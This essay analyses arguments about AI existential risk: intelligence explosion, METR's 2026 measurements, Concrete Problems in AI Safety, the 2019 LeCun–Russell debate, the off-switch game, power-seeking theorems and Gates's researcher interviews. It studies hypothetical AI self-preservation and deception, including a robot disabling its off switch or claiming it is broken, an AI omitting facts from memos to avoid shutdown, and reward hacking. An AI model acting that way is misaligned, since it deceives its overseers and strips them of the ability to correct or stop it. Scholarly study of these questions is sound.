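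His main practical worry was that distant dangers would distract people from near-term misuse of AI. MIRI expected attention to one danger to draw attention to the other. It also argued that starting early would do little harm if the problem turned out to be easy, while starting late could do great harm if it was hard. The claim that starting early would do little harm depends on the researchers having nothing equally urgent to work on, which Ng and Cegłowski both denied.

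### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

If AI could improve itself, a system that seemed decades from danger might become dangerous within months. In this scenario, called an intelligence explosion, a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, at increasing speed. François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017).

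Chollet saw intelligence as a fit between a mind, a body and surroundings, not a quantity inside a brain that can be increased without limit. A human brain in an octopus's body, he argued, would probably not survive for long. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs mostly lead ordinary lives, which suggests that circumstances limit what a brain can achieve. He argued that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He added that no individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and that if anyone does, it will be a civilisation working over a long time.

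He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which produces instruments and methods that make further research easier. Yet by his estimate, science advances at a roughly steady pace even though the number of researchers grows exponentially. Each field uses up its easy discoveries, and coordinating more people takes more effort. He expected self-improving AI to meet similar bottlenecks.

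Chollet had cited a theorem that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that December that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of those problems, so one mind can be better than another at nearly everything that matters. He also argued that the brain must account for much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home has books, tools and human company but still does not learn physics. He considered high-IQ people a poor test of how much the brain matters, because all human brains are very similar.

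MIRI had already answered Cegłowski's version of the argument about civilisation, arguing that a computer system need not be a lone genius because its owner can run many copies, and each can immediately share what it learns with the others. Chollet's comparison with science is stronger. Advocates can reply that hiring more scientists is different from making every scientist cleverer, which nobody has tried. That is a reason to doubt his forecast, but it doesn't show that returns will grow.

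Some direct evidence now comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

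In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expected AI to automate AI research much sooner, but he became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires each improvement to produce enough further progress to keep the acceleration going. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any gain, but such a shortage could still appear later. The bottlenecks Chollet described have therefore not stopped the first stage of self-improvement, but they may stop a later one.

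The danger-by-default argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Its first step requires AI to become more capable than people, which could happen gradually. Speed matters mainly to the fifth step, which is about correcting errors in time.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The best answer to Ng's second claim came from inside his own field. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and argued that researchers could discuss these productively without extreme scenarios. Their main example was a cleaning robot in an office, with five problems:

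- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should treat a sweet wrapper differently from a lost phone, but its owner has no time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
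- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The vase shows why the first of these is difficult. The robot's objective rewards only a clean floor, so the robot has no reason to avoid breaking a vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but could never list everything else in the room. A more general solution is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But if the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving things. The paper suggests comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but someone must still decide which differences count, and doing nothing is itself dangerous for some machines, such as a car at high speed.

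Wiener's 1960 example of a bottle factory had the same fault, because the factory's objective left out something the owner cared about. Amodei and his colleagues turned this worry into experiments that a student could run on existing software. A researcher could work on them while believing that superintelligence was centuries away or impossible. This was the first large change to the case for risk that came from the exchange with capabilities researchers. MIRI soon drew on the paper, referring Cegłowski's readers to its discussion of low-impact systems as a way to build a machine with limited goals.

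The new version was easier to accept partly because it claimed less. A robot can break a vase without causing a catastrophe, seeking power or resisting shutdown. Someone could accept all five problems as ordinary engineering and still reject the second and fourth steps of the danger-by-default argument. Advocates spent much of 2021 to 2024 trying to connect those problems to that argument in terms that machine-learning researchers would accept.

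### How far away is it now?

Ng's timeline of hundreds or thousands of years now looks very unlikely. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

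METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do any job for 27 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

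Sceptics now argue about how far such tests are from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it sets for employees. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). These results are a serious objection to forecasts of AGI within a year or two, but they don't support the view that it is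 centuries away.

Experts expect AGI later than METR's trend might suggest. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, defined as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. Etzioni had set the foreseeable horizon at 25 years, which from 2026 includes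 2050.

These forecasts may prove too late. Experts on the same panel expected the best 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. AI seems to have done so in September 2026, as Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The outside view once supported Cegłowski, but it now gives some reason to expect AI sooner than experts predict, at least for work that a computer can check. It is weaker evidence about a standard as broad as the panel's, which requires success in every office job.

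A shorter timeline supports only the first step of the danger-by-default argument, that people will build AI more capable than themselves. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI will arrive in 2030 has learned nothing about whether it will pursue goals, whether those goals will be harmful, or whether people will notice in time. The argument is about what would happen without precautions, so having less time to take them does not support it, though it matters a great deal to anyone who already accepts the other steps.

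## 2019: Whether a machine would resist being switched off

The fourth step of the danger-by-default argument is that most goals give an AI a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. In autumn 2019 several leading researchers argued about this step in the comments under a Facebook post. The post linked to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article by Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador that Scientific American had published on 26 September. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Zador was a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

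### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun and Zador argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors, whose intelligence helped them gain social rank and have more offspring. But intelligence, they wrote, is only the ability to gain knowledge and use it to pursue a goal. Like horns, it can help an animal dominate others, but it doesn't create the wish to do so. Animals want to survive because of natural selection, which AI never went through, so AI can serve whatever goals people give it.

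They supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They were more worried about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

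This is a good answer to the plot of *The Terminator*, but it rules out only a survival instinct that came from evolution, and a machine might protect itself for other reasons. Elliot Olds, one of the first people to comment, suggested that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it making money.

Stuart Russell then gave the example that made the thread famous, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves in full. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists an agent's possible situations and actions, where each action leads and how much reward it brings. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance that a human will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot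 needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to press the button, because pressing it is part of the best plan for getting the coffee.

Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the argument to LeCun "in very simple terms", and LeCun complained in the thread that Russell had called him stupid. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

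The central question was whether a machine must value its own survival before it will protect itself. Russell was right that it need not, and LeCun more or less conceded this by moving on to what designers would do about it. Advocates still use versions of Russell's argument. When a reporter asked Hinton whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive (Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI*, 2026).

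### The coffee robot in numbers

Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering the coffee and 0 to everything else, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.8. If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee, and its expected value is 0.99 after subtracting 0.01 for the time and effort. A robot that chooses the option with the higher expected value will disable the switch.

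The robot's designers can add a penalty for disabling the switch. Disabling it is better by 0.19, so any penalty above 0.19 makes leaving it alone the better choice. This is the kind of safeguard LeCun had in mind, and it works in this example, but only for the actions it covers. The robot could still lock the kitchen door or tell its owner that the switch is broken. If such an action removes the risk of shutdown and reduces the robot's reward by less than 0.2, it is better than doing nothing.

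The penalty must also match the value of the task. If the task is worth 100, disabling the switch is still better by 19.99, so a penalty designed for fetching coffee makes almost no difference.

In general, the robot gains by disabling the switch when the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task is greater than what the robot loses by disabling it. Russell could say that the robot would act on any chance of shutdown, "however small", because in his example it lost nothing by pressing the button. Zador objected, in effect, that the robot would lose a lot. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent takes a great risk by killing people, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves, and that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638,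 which is correct but hardly the natural answer.

Russell replied that researchers also want to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador gave good reasons to think that murder is rarely the easiest way to protect a plan. But the fourth step is only that an AI would have a reason to avoid shutdown, and Zador's force field is an example of avoiding it. Their disagreement depended on how hard it is for a machine to resist, and resisting probably gets easier as machines become more capable.

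LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off. This is correct, and AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a similar exception for agents that are easily satisfied or care only about the near future. But the robot still has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives, and a robot that must bring coffee every morning always has one. How much the exception helps depends on whether people give AI short tasks or ongoing ones.

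### Would designers add the right safeguards?

LeCun's main reply was that nobody competent would build Russell's robot. He wrote that someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and incompetent to leave out a way of adding more safeguards when it misbehaved. He compared such a machine to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which he saw no reason for anyone to build.

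Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, similarly asked why anyone would build machines that do not share our values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, because the standard method in AI is to choose a fixed objective and build a machine that optimises it. One of his examples was social media software that maximises clicks. Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, added that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

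LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He saw this as ordinary engineering, in which bad effects appear and people correct them. Russell saw it as proof of his case, since Facebook would not have changed the objective unless it had been wrong. The episode supports both of them, because competent people made the kind of mistake that LeCun said only stupid people would make, and they also noticed it and changed course.

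LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while society can shape people only from outside, through education and law. He thought that threats to human existence would have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell asked who had designed climate change. He argued that fossil-fuel companies were built to make profits, and that when they foresaw global warming, they campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. Although a company is not a computer program, the comparison shows how something built for a harmless purpose can become powerful enough to fight attempts to correct it.

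Towards the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be easy to change and people must change them when something goes wrong. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

The central question in the argument about safeguards was whether a machine would let people correct its objective. If somebody changes the objective of Russell's robot from coffee to tea, it will fetch less coffee, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent shutdown. Facebook's software had no way to stop engineers from changing its objective. LeCun's plan to correct objectives as problems appear therefore works only if machines accept correction or are too weak to prevent it.

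LeCun also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses that have no intelligence. He added that a second machine designed only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Stopping a rogue AI is much broader than the narrow tasks, such as chess, where that is often true, because the defender has to anticipate anything the rogue might try. Russell found the idea of a second machine "frankly terrifying". LeCun later explained that he was thinking of police with jurisdiction only over AI systems. They disagreed about whether the second machine would be easier to align than the first.

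Bengio did the most to keep the argument going. He asked LeCun to answer Russell, then summarised both sides and suggested that they disagreed partly about how much risk was acceptable. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell was not. Bengio agreed that people have more control over machines than over each other. But he worried that as an agent becomes more powerful, it can exploit a flawed objective more easily and each mistake does more harm, which leaves less time to react.

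LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI could set the objectives, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from those another network produces. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network trains against it, that network ends up producing a single kind of output. A system that optimises hard against an imperfect judge learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

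LeCun also thought the debate was premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without regard to the objective, so it could not invent new ways to pursue that objective. Until someone had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, they were arguing about the sex of angels. Russell answered that people can see that a wrong objective would be a problem without knowing how a future machine will pursue it. LeCun's description was fair at the time, but AI agents now find their own ways to complete long tasks, and researchers have tested how language models behave when they face shutdown.

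### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's own remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He had already helped to work out a simple case in which a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her is u, and it has three options:

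- **Act at once**, which yields u.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.
- **Tell the human its plan and wait.** She knows u, so she lets the robot continue if u is positive and switches it off if u is negative.

A robot that waits gets u when u is positive and 0 when it is not. It can therefore expect E[max(u, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks u might be. A robot that decides alone must choose before it knows u, so the best it can expect is max(E[u], 0). Waiting is never worse:

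E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that u is +1 and a 0.4 chance that it is −1. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Waiting yields 0.6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Unlike the coffee robot, which loses when someone reaches for the switch, this robot learns that it was about to make a mistake.

Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to modify an agent's goals so that it would accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch working, but only if several conditions hold.

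The switch is useful to the robot only if the robot is uncertain about u. If it is sure that u is +1, it expects a payoff of 1 whether it acts or waits.

The human must also be a good enough judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Suppose the human in the numerical example makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting then yields 0.6 − e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that its action is good, acting yields 0.9 and waiting yields 0.95 − e, so it will wait only if e is below 0.05. In both cases the robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong. A machine that becomes much better informed than people, and knows it, could therefore stop deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling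 game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty is not always enough.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. Designers also cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a system less valuable, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

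The largest assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the human. The game shows that such a robot would accept correction, but not how to train one. It is still a useful answer to the claim that any intelligent agent must resist shutdown, and Bengio wrote in the thread that he liked the approach. For an advocate, it moves much of the difficulty from the fourth step back to the third.

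### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to prove a general version of Russell's claim when the Facebook argument began. That December he and his co-authors released the first version of what became *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They fixed an environment and asked what the best behaviour would be under many different reward functions.

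They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in situation s, their measure is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the total finite. Suppose each situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down has one future, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two situations to stay in can take the better one, so its power is 2/3.

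The proof works by counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example in which the video-game character Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible assignments, and survival is the better choice in the other four. If there were 99 ways to survive, death would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

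If one action leaves open a copy of every future that another leaves open, the general theorems imply that at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as the second. An agent that has been shut down has no further options, so agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. Russell's coffee robot is therefore an example of a general tendency.

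Turner and colleagues note that their results apply to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and that real systems rarely behave optimally. The theorems cover avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but it is only a conjecture that agents would also take resources from others. The theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

The 2022 sequel drops the requirement of optimal behaviour. It requires only that people can redirect the decision procedure by changing its settings. For example, a program might take a number from 1 to 6 and send Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. Five of the six settings keep him alive, even though the program is not optimising anything. A program that always chooses the ghost cannot be redirected, so the theorem does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more useful training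 methods will be easier to redirect, because people want to train AI for many different tasks.

In his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner criticised both sides of the Facebook argument. He thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a trained system learns to seek power, given the environment and what people believe about the system's objective. The criticism is fair, because Russell had shown that a simple goal can lead to resistance and LeCun that it need not, but neither had shown how often it would happen, and only Bengio's remark about 99.9 per cent came close to addressing that question.

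The theorems do not supply that probability either, because they count every arrangement of rewards equally and designers do not choose one at random. Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options produces many more arrangements that favour crime. But the extra options do not make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime, because he did not get his values at random. An advocate can reply that training an AI is also better than choosing its values at random, but may not be good enough.

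He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless situations, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either we could easily remove the danger by telling machines about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat the whole network much like being switched off. In the second case, we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of situations.

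This is a strong objection to treating the counts as probabilities. It does not affect Russell's original example, because a robot that wants only coffee would have no reason to enter a Dreamland that has no coffee. Thorstad's remaining objection is that "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. To argue that such power would lead to catastrophe, an advocate still has to say something about which goals AI will have.

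Turner later rejected one of his own assumptions. In a note added to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he calls it a misconception that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. Rewards change the network during training, but the resulting network may not pursue reward at all. If he is right, Russell and LeCun both oversimplified. Rewarding a system for fetching coffee may not make coffee its overriding goal, and penalising it for touching its off switch may not give it the goal of leaving the switch alone.

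### Whether AI should have goals at all

LeCun's preferred design avoids part of this problem. He had written in the thread that autonomous machines would need an objective with a trainable part, so that their handlers could teach them to behave. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes such a machine. It has a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores those results. The designers fix part of the cost, and the machine learns the rest. It plans by searching for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so a safeguard written into the fixed part directly affects each decision.

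But Russell's example also fits this kind of machine best. The machine searches for the plan that best meets its objectives, so if resisting shutdown is useful and the safeguards do not cover some way of doing it, the search may find that way. The safeguards also depend on the accuracy of the world model, because a penalty for harming people has no effect on a plan whose harm the machine fails to predict.

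LeCun remains unworried about the near future. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* reports that LeCun, by then head of the company AMI, said in New Delhi in 2026 that machines were still far from rivalling human intelligence. He thought AI was better seen as a tool that amplifies people, and he expected the real breakthrough to come from world models, not language models.

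Bengio, who took a position near the middle in the 2019 argument, now wants to build powerful AI without goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would also have a model of the world but would use it only to explain observations and answer questions, with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. A system that isn't trying to bring anything about has no reason to resist being switched off. The proposal is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, and it faces the same commercial pressure to become an agent.

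By 2026, LeCun and Bengio disagreed about whether AI should have goals at all. LeCun wants machines that pursue objectives within limits set by their designers, and Bengio doubts that anyone can yet set those limits reliably enough for very capable machines. Bengio's proposal does allow for other people building agents, since his Scientist AI could check an agent's planned actions and block any that seemed too likely to cause harm. In 2019, LeCun had also wanted to use one AI to police another. Bengio's warning that a learned judge can be biased applies to Scientist AI too.

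## 2022: What 97 machine-learning researchers said when asked

Nobody could tell from the 2019 argument how many researchers agreed with LeCun and how many with Russell. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in individual video calls of 40 to 60 minutes and presented arguments that AI could be dangerous. Gates asked the researchers for their reasons and often argued with them, whereas Etzioni's poll had recorded only which of four dates they chose.

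### The sample and the script

Gates chose 92 of the 97 from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The other five, mostly senior researchers at particular organisations, came from recommendations, according to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). About two thirds of the 97 worked only in universities and about a fifth only in industry. Thirty-eight were PhD students, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States, and the median age was about 30.

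The project's overview page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 as randomly chosen, but Gates recalled in a forum comment that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference authors emailed had responded, which favoured friendly people who had time to talk or wanted the payment. Gates's email asked about AI's benefits and risks without mentioning AI safety, so it probably did not attract many people who were already worried.

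Gates first asked each researcher what excited and worried them about AI, then what the world might look like 50 or more years ahead. Most had never thought that far ahead. Gates then asked three main questions, giving a short speech before each.

Before the first question, Gates described ten years of progress up to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the money, talent and competition likely to produce more progress. Gates then asked whether and when AI would have the mental abilities to do every current job, including scientist and chief executive.

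For the second question, Gates imagined telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Researchers find it hard to turn such instructions into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates asked interviewees whether they agreed that very intelligent AI would therefore not pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this would be dangerous.

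In the third question, the same AI needs people to approve its big plans, and they want a one-page memo about each. It notices that certain facts lead them to shut it down, so it leaves those facts out. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and whether this was dangerous. Zador had objected that killing people is a very risky way to protect a plan. The memo is a better example than Russell's coffee robot in this respect, because leaving out a fact carries almost no risk for the AI.

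If there was time, Gates also asked about policy and colleagues' views, whether the researcher had heard of AI safety, and whether they would work on it.

Gates was not a neutral interviewer. That June, Gates (2022) told a Stanford audience that there was a very good possibility of dying early because of AGI. Gates also made the advocates' case before asking the questions, so the answers are reactions to an argument rather than opinions the researchers had formed on their own.

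### Two conversations

*Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022) is the transcript of a conversation with an anonymous computational neuroscientist, who expected AGI to take more than 50 years and would not give a more exact estimate. The neuroscientist said that progress looked exponential, but so does the beginning of any curve that later levels off. The neuroscientist also said that researchers did not understand their own networks and so would get stuck when progress slowed. Gates replied that DeepMind and OpenAI kept getting unexpected results without that understanding. The neuroscientist called the results extremely impressive but remained sceptical.

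The neuroscientist agreed completely with the argument about the AI chief executive, but mainly for a different reason. Gates had described how hard it is to put human wishes into mathematics, while the neuroscientist doubted that a society or a company could ever agree on what those wishes were. Gates answered that it might be hard even with one person.

The neuroscientist thought the shutdown argument depended on the objective, and found it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would tell such a machine to maximise profit and not happiness. LeCun had said much the same about "moronic objectives". The neuroscientist added that even a better objective could have many harmful results in a large system. Russell would probably have replied by asking whether a machine told to maximise happiness would also have a reason to stay switched on, but Gates did not ask this.

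The neuroscientist said that to work on the problem, they would need evidence that AI was heading towards an existential risk within a few years, or that computational neuroscience was contributing to it. These conditions, rather than either argument, turned out to be the crux. Gates agreed that computational neuroscience probably wasn't contributing, and did not expect the danger in the next couple of years, so by the neuroscientist's own standard there was no reason to act. At the end of the interview, the neuroscientist reported no particular change of mind.

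The conversation in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022) went differently. Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI, and Gates never mentioned the AI chief executive. Duvenaud compared humanity's likely position to that of monkeys, who have no say in what people do with their jungles. He also worried about ordinary institutions. He thought the world could become a permanent dystopia like North Korea even without AI, and that AI would make such control easier. He wondered why people in AI safety didn't talk about this more.

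Duvenaud thought that current safety research was doomed to fall short, but he could think of nothing better for safety researchers to do. He also feared that the field would get worse if it grew too fast and attracted people who wanted status. Arguments meant only for sceptics would have done little to answer these concerns.

### How many accepted the arguments

Seventy-three of the 97 (75 per cent) said at some point that AGI would come. Of these, 32 per cent thought it would take up to 50 years, 40 per cent said 50 to 200 years, 18 per cent said more than 200, and 28 per cent gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some people gave more than one answer.

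Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never come. The most common reason was that they could not see current progress leading to it. Others thought that a machine could not be creative, would need a body, or could not be built until people fully understood the brain. Nine of the 30 also gave a date, and in the four cases that the analysts checked, the person had said "never" first. Some people seem to have changed their views considerably within an hour, though they may have given a date only because the interviewer kept asking for one.

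The researchers gave these opinions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of them did not know what the best systems of early 2022 could do, so objections based on AI progress at the time are probably the most outdated.

Of the 97 researchers, 55 (57 per cent) said at some point that the alignment argument was valid, and the same number said so of the shutdown argument. These counts include anyone who ever called the argument valid, whatever else they said. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, and 51 the shutdown argument. Since 95 people answered the question about alignment and 91 the one about shutdown, at least 18 must have called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, and at least 15 the shutdown argument. At most 37 people therefore accepted the alignment argument without ever rejecting it, and at most 40 the shutdown argument.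 Whether a modest majority or a minority of these researchers agreed with the advocates depends on whether people who gave both answers are counted as agreeing.

One person, who was not Gates, sorted most of the answers into categories. The sorting was not blind, so what that person already knew about a researcher could have affected how they read an unclear answer, and Gates did not check every label.

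The wording of the alignment question also made it easy to agree with. A system that falls slightly short of its designers' intentions has failed to do *exactly* what they intended, like Thorstad's AI that cares a little too much about green tea. The question also described this as dangerous, but someone could say yes while thinking of accidents far smaller than a catastrophe.

Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers were much less willing to accept the shutdown argument than the alignment argument. But in the final counts, equal numbers accepted each argument, and slightly fewer objected to the shutdown argument. Gates may have been remembering how strongly people objected, which the counts do not measure.

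### Why people rejected them

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument most often gave these reasons:

- Developers will solve such problems in the normal course of building AI.
- People are not aligned with each other either, and society copes.
- Developers will test systems and fix faults before releasing them.
- Nobody will design the objective in a way that causes the problem.
- AI does not need to be perfectly aligned.

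The first category covered many different remarks. Only the objection about designing the objective clearly denies that AI's goals will differ from what people want. Researchers who expected testing to work accepted that there would be faults, and those who said perfection was unnecessary accepted that there would be a mismatch but expected it to be tolerable. Many of these researchers were therefore disputing how bad the mismatch would be and whether people would correct it in time, which are the weakest points in many versions of the danger-by-default argument. An advocate who gave them more examples of misbehaving software would not have answered their objections, because they already accepted that there would be faults.

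Gates found the first objection puzzling, because AI companies might have no economic reason to align their systems perfectly. Gates replied to the comparison with people that most people have little power and all share a biology, while an AI could have much stranger values. The comparison is stronger than this reply suggests, since societies do control powerful people whose aims they dislike, through laws, rivals and elections. But those controls work because no one person can outthink or outfight everyone else, and advocates doubt that this will be true of AI.

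The two most common objections to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design an objective that gave a machine an incentive to avoid shutdown, and that people or other AI systems would watch for trouble. LeCun had made both in 2019. Other researchers said people could physically stop the machine, or could simply not tell it that it could be shut down. Gates replied that a machine clever enough to be useful would probably work that out.

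Gates was more sympathetic to people who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates agreed that someone worried about AI in the 1950s could have done little without knowing about deep learning. This is the same as Ng's second claim, that useful work is not yet possible. How much it matters depends on how soon one expects AGI.

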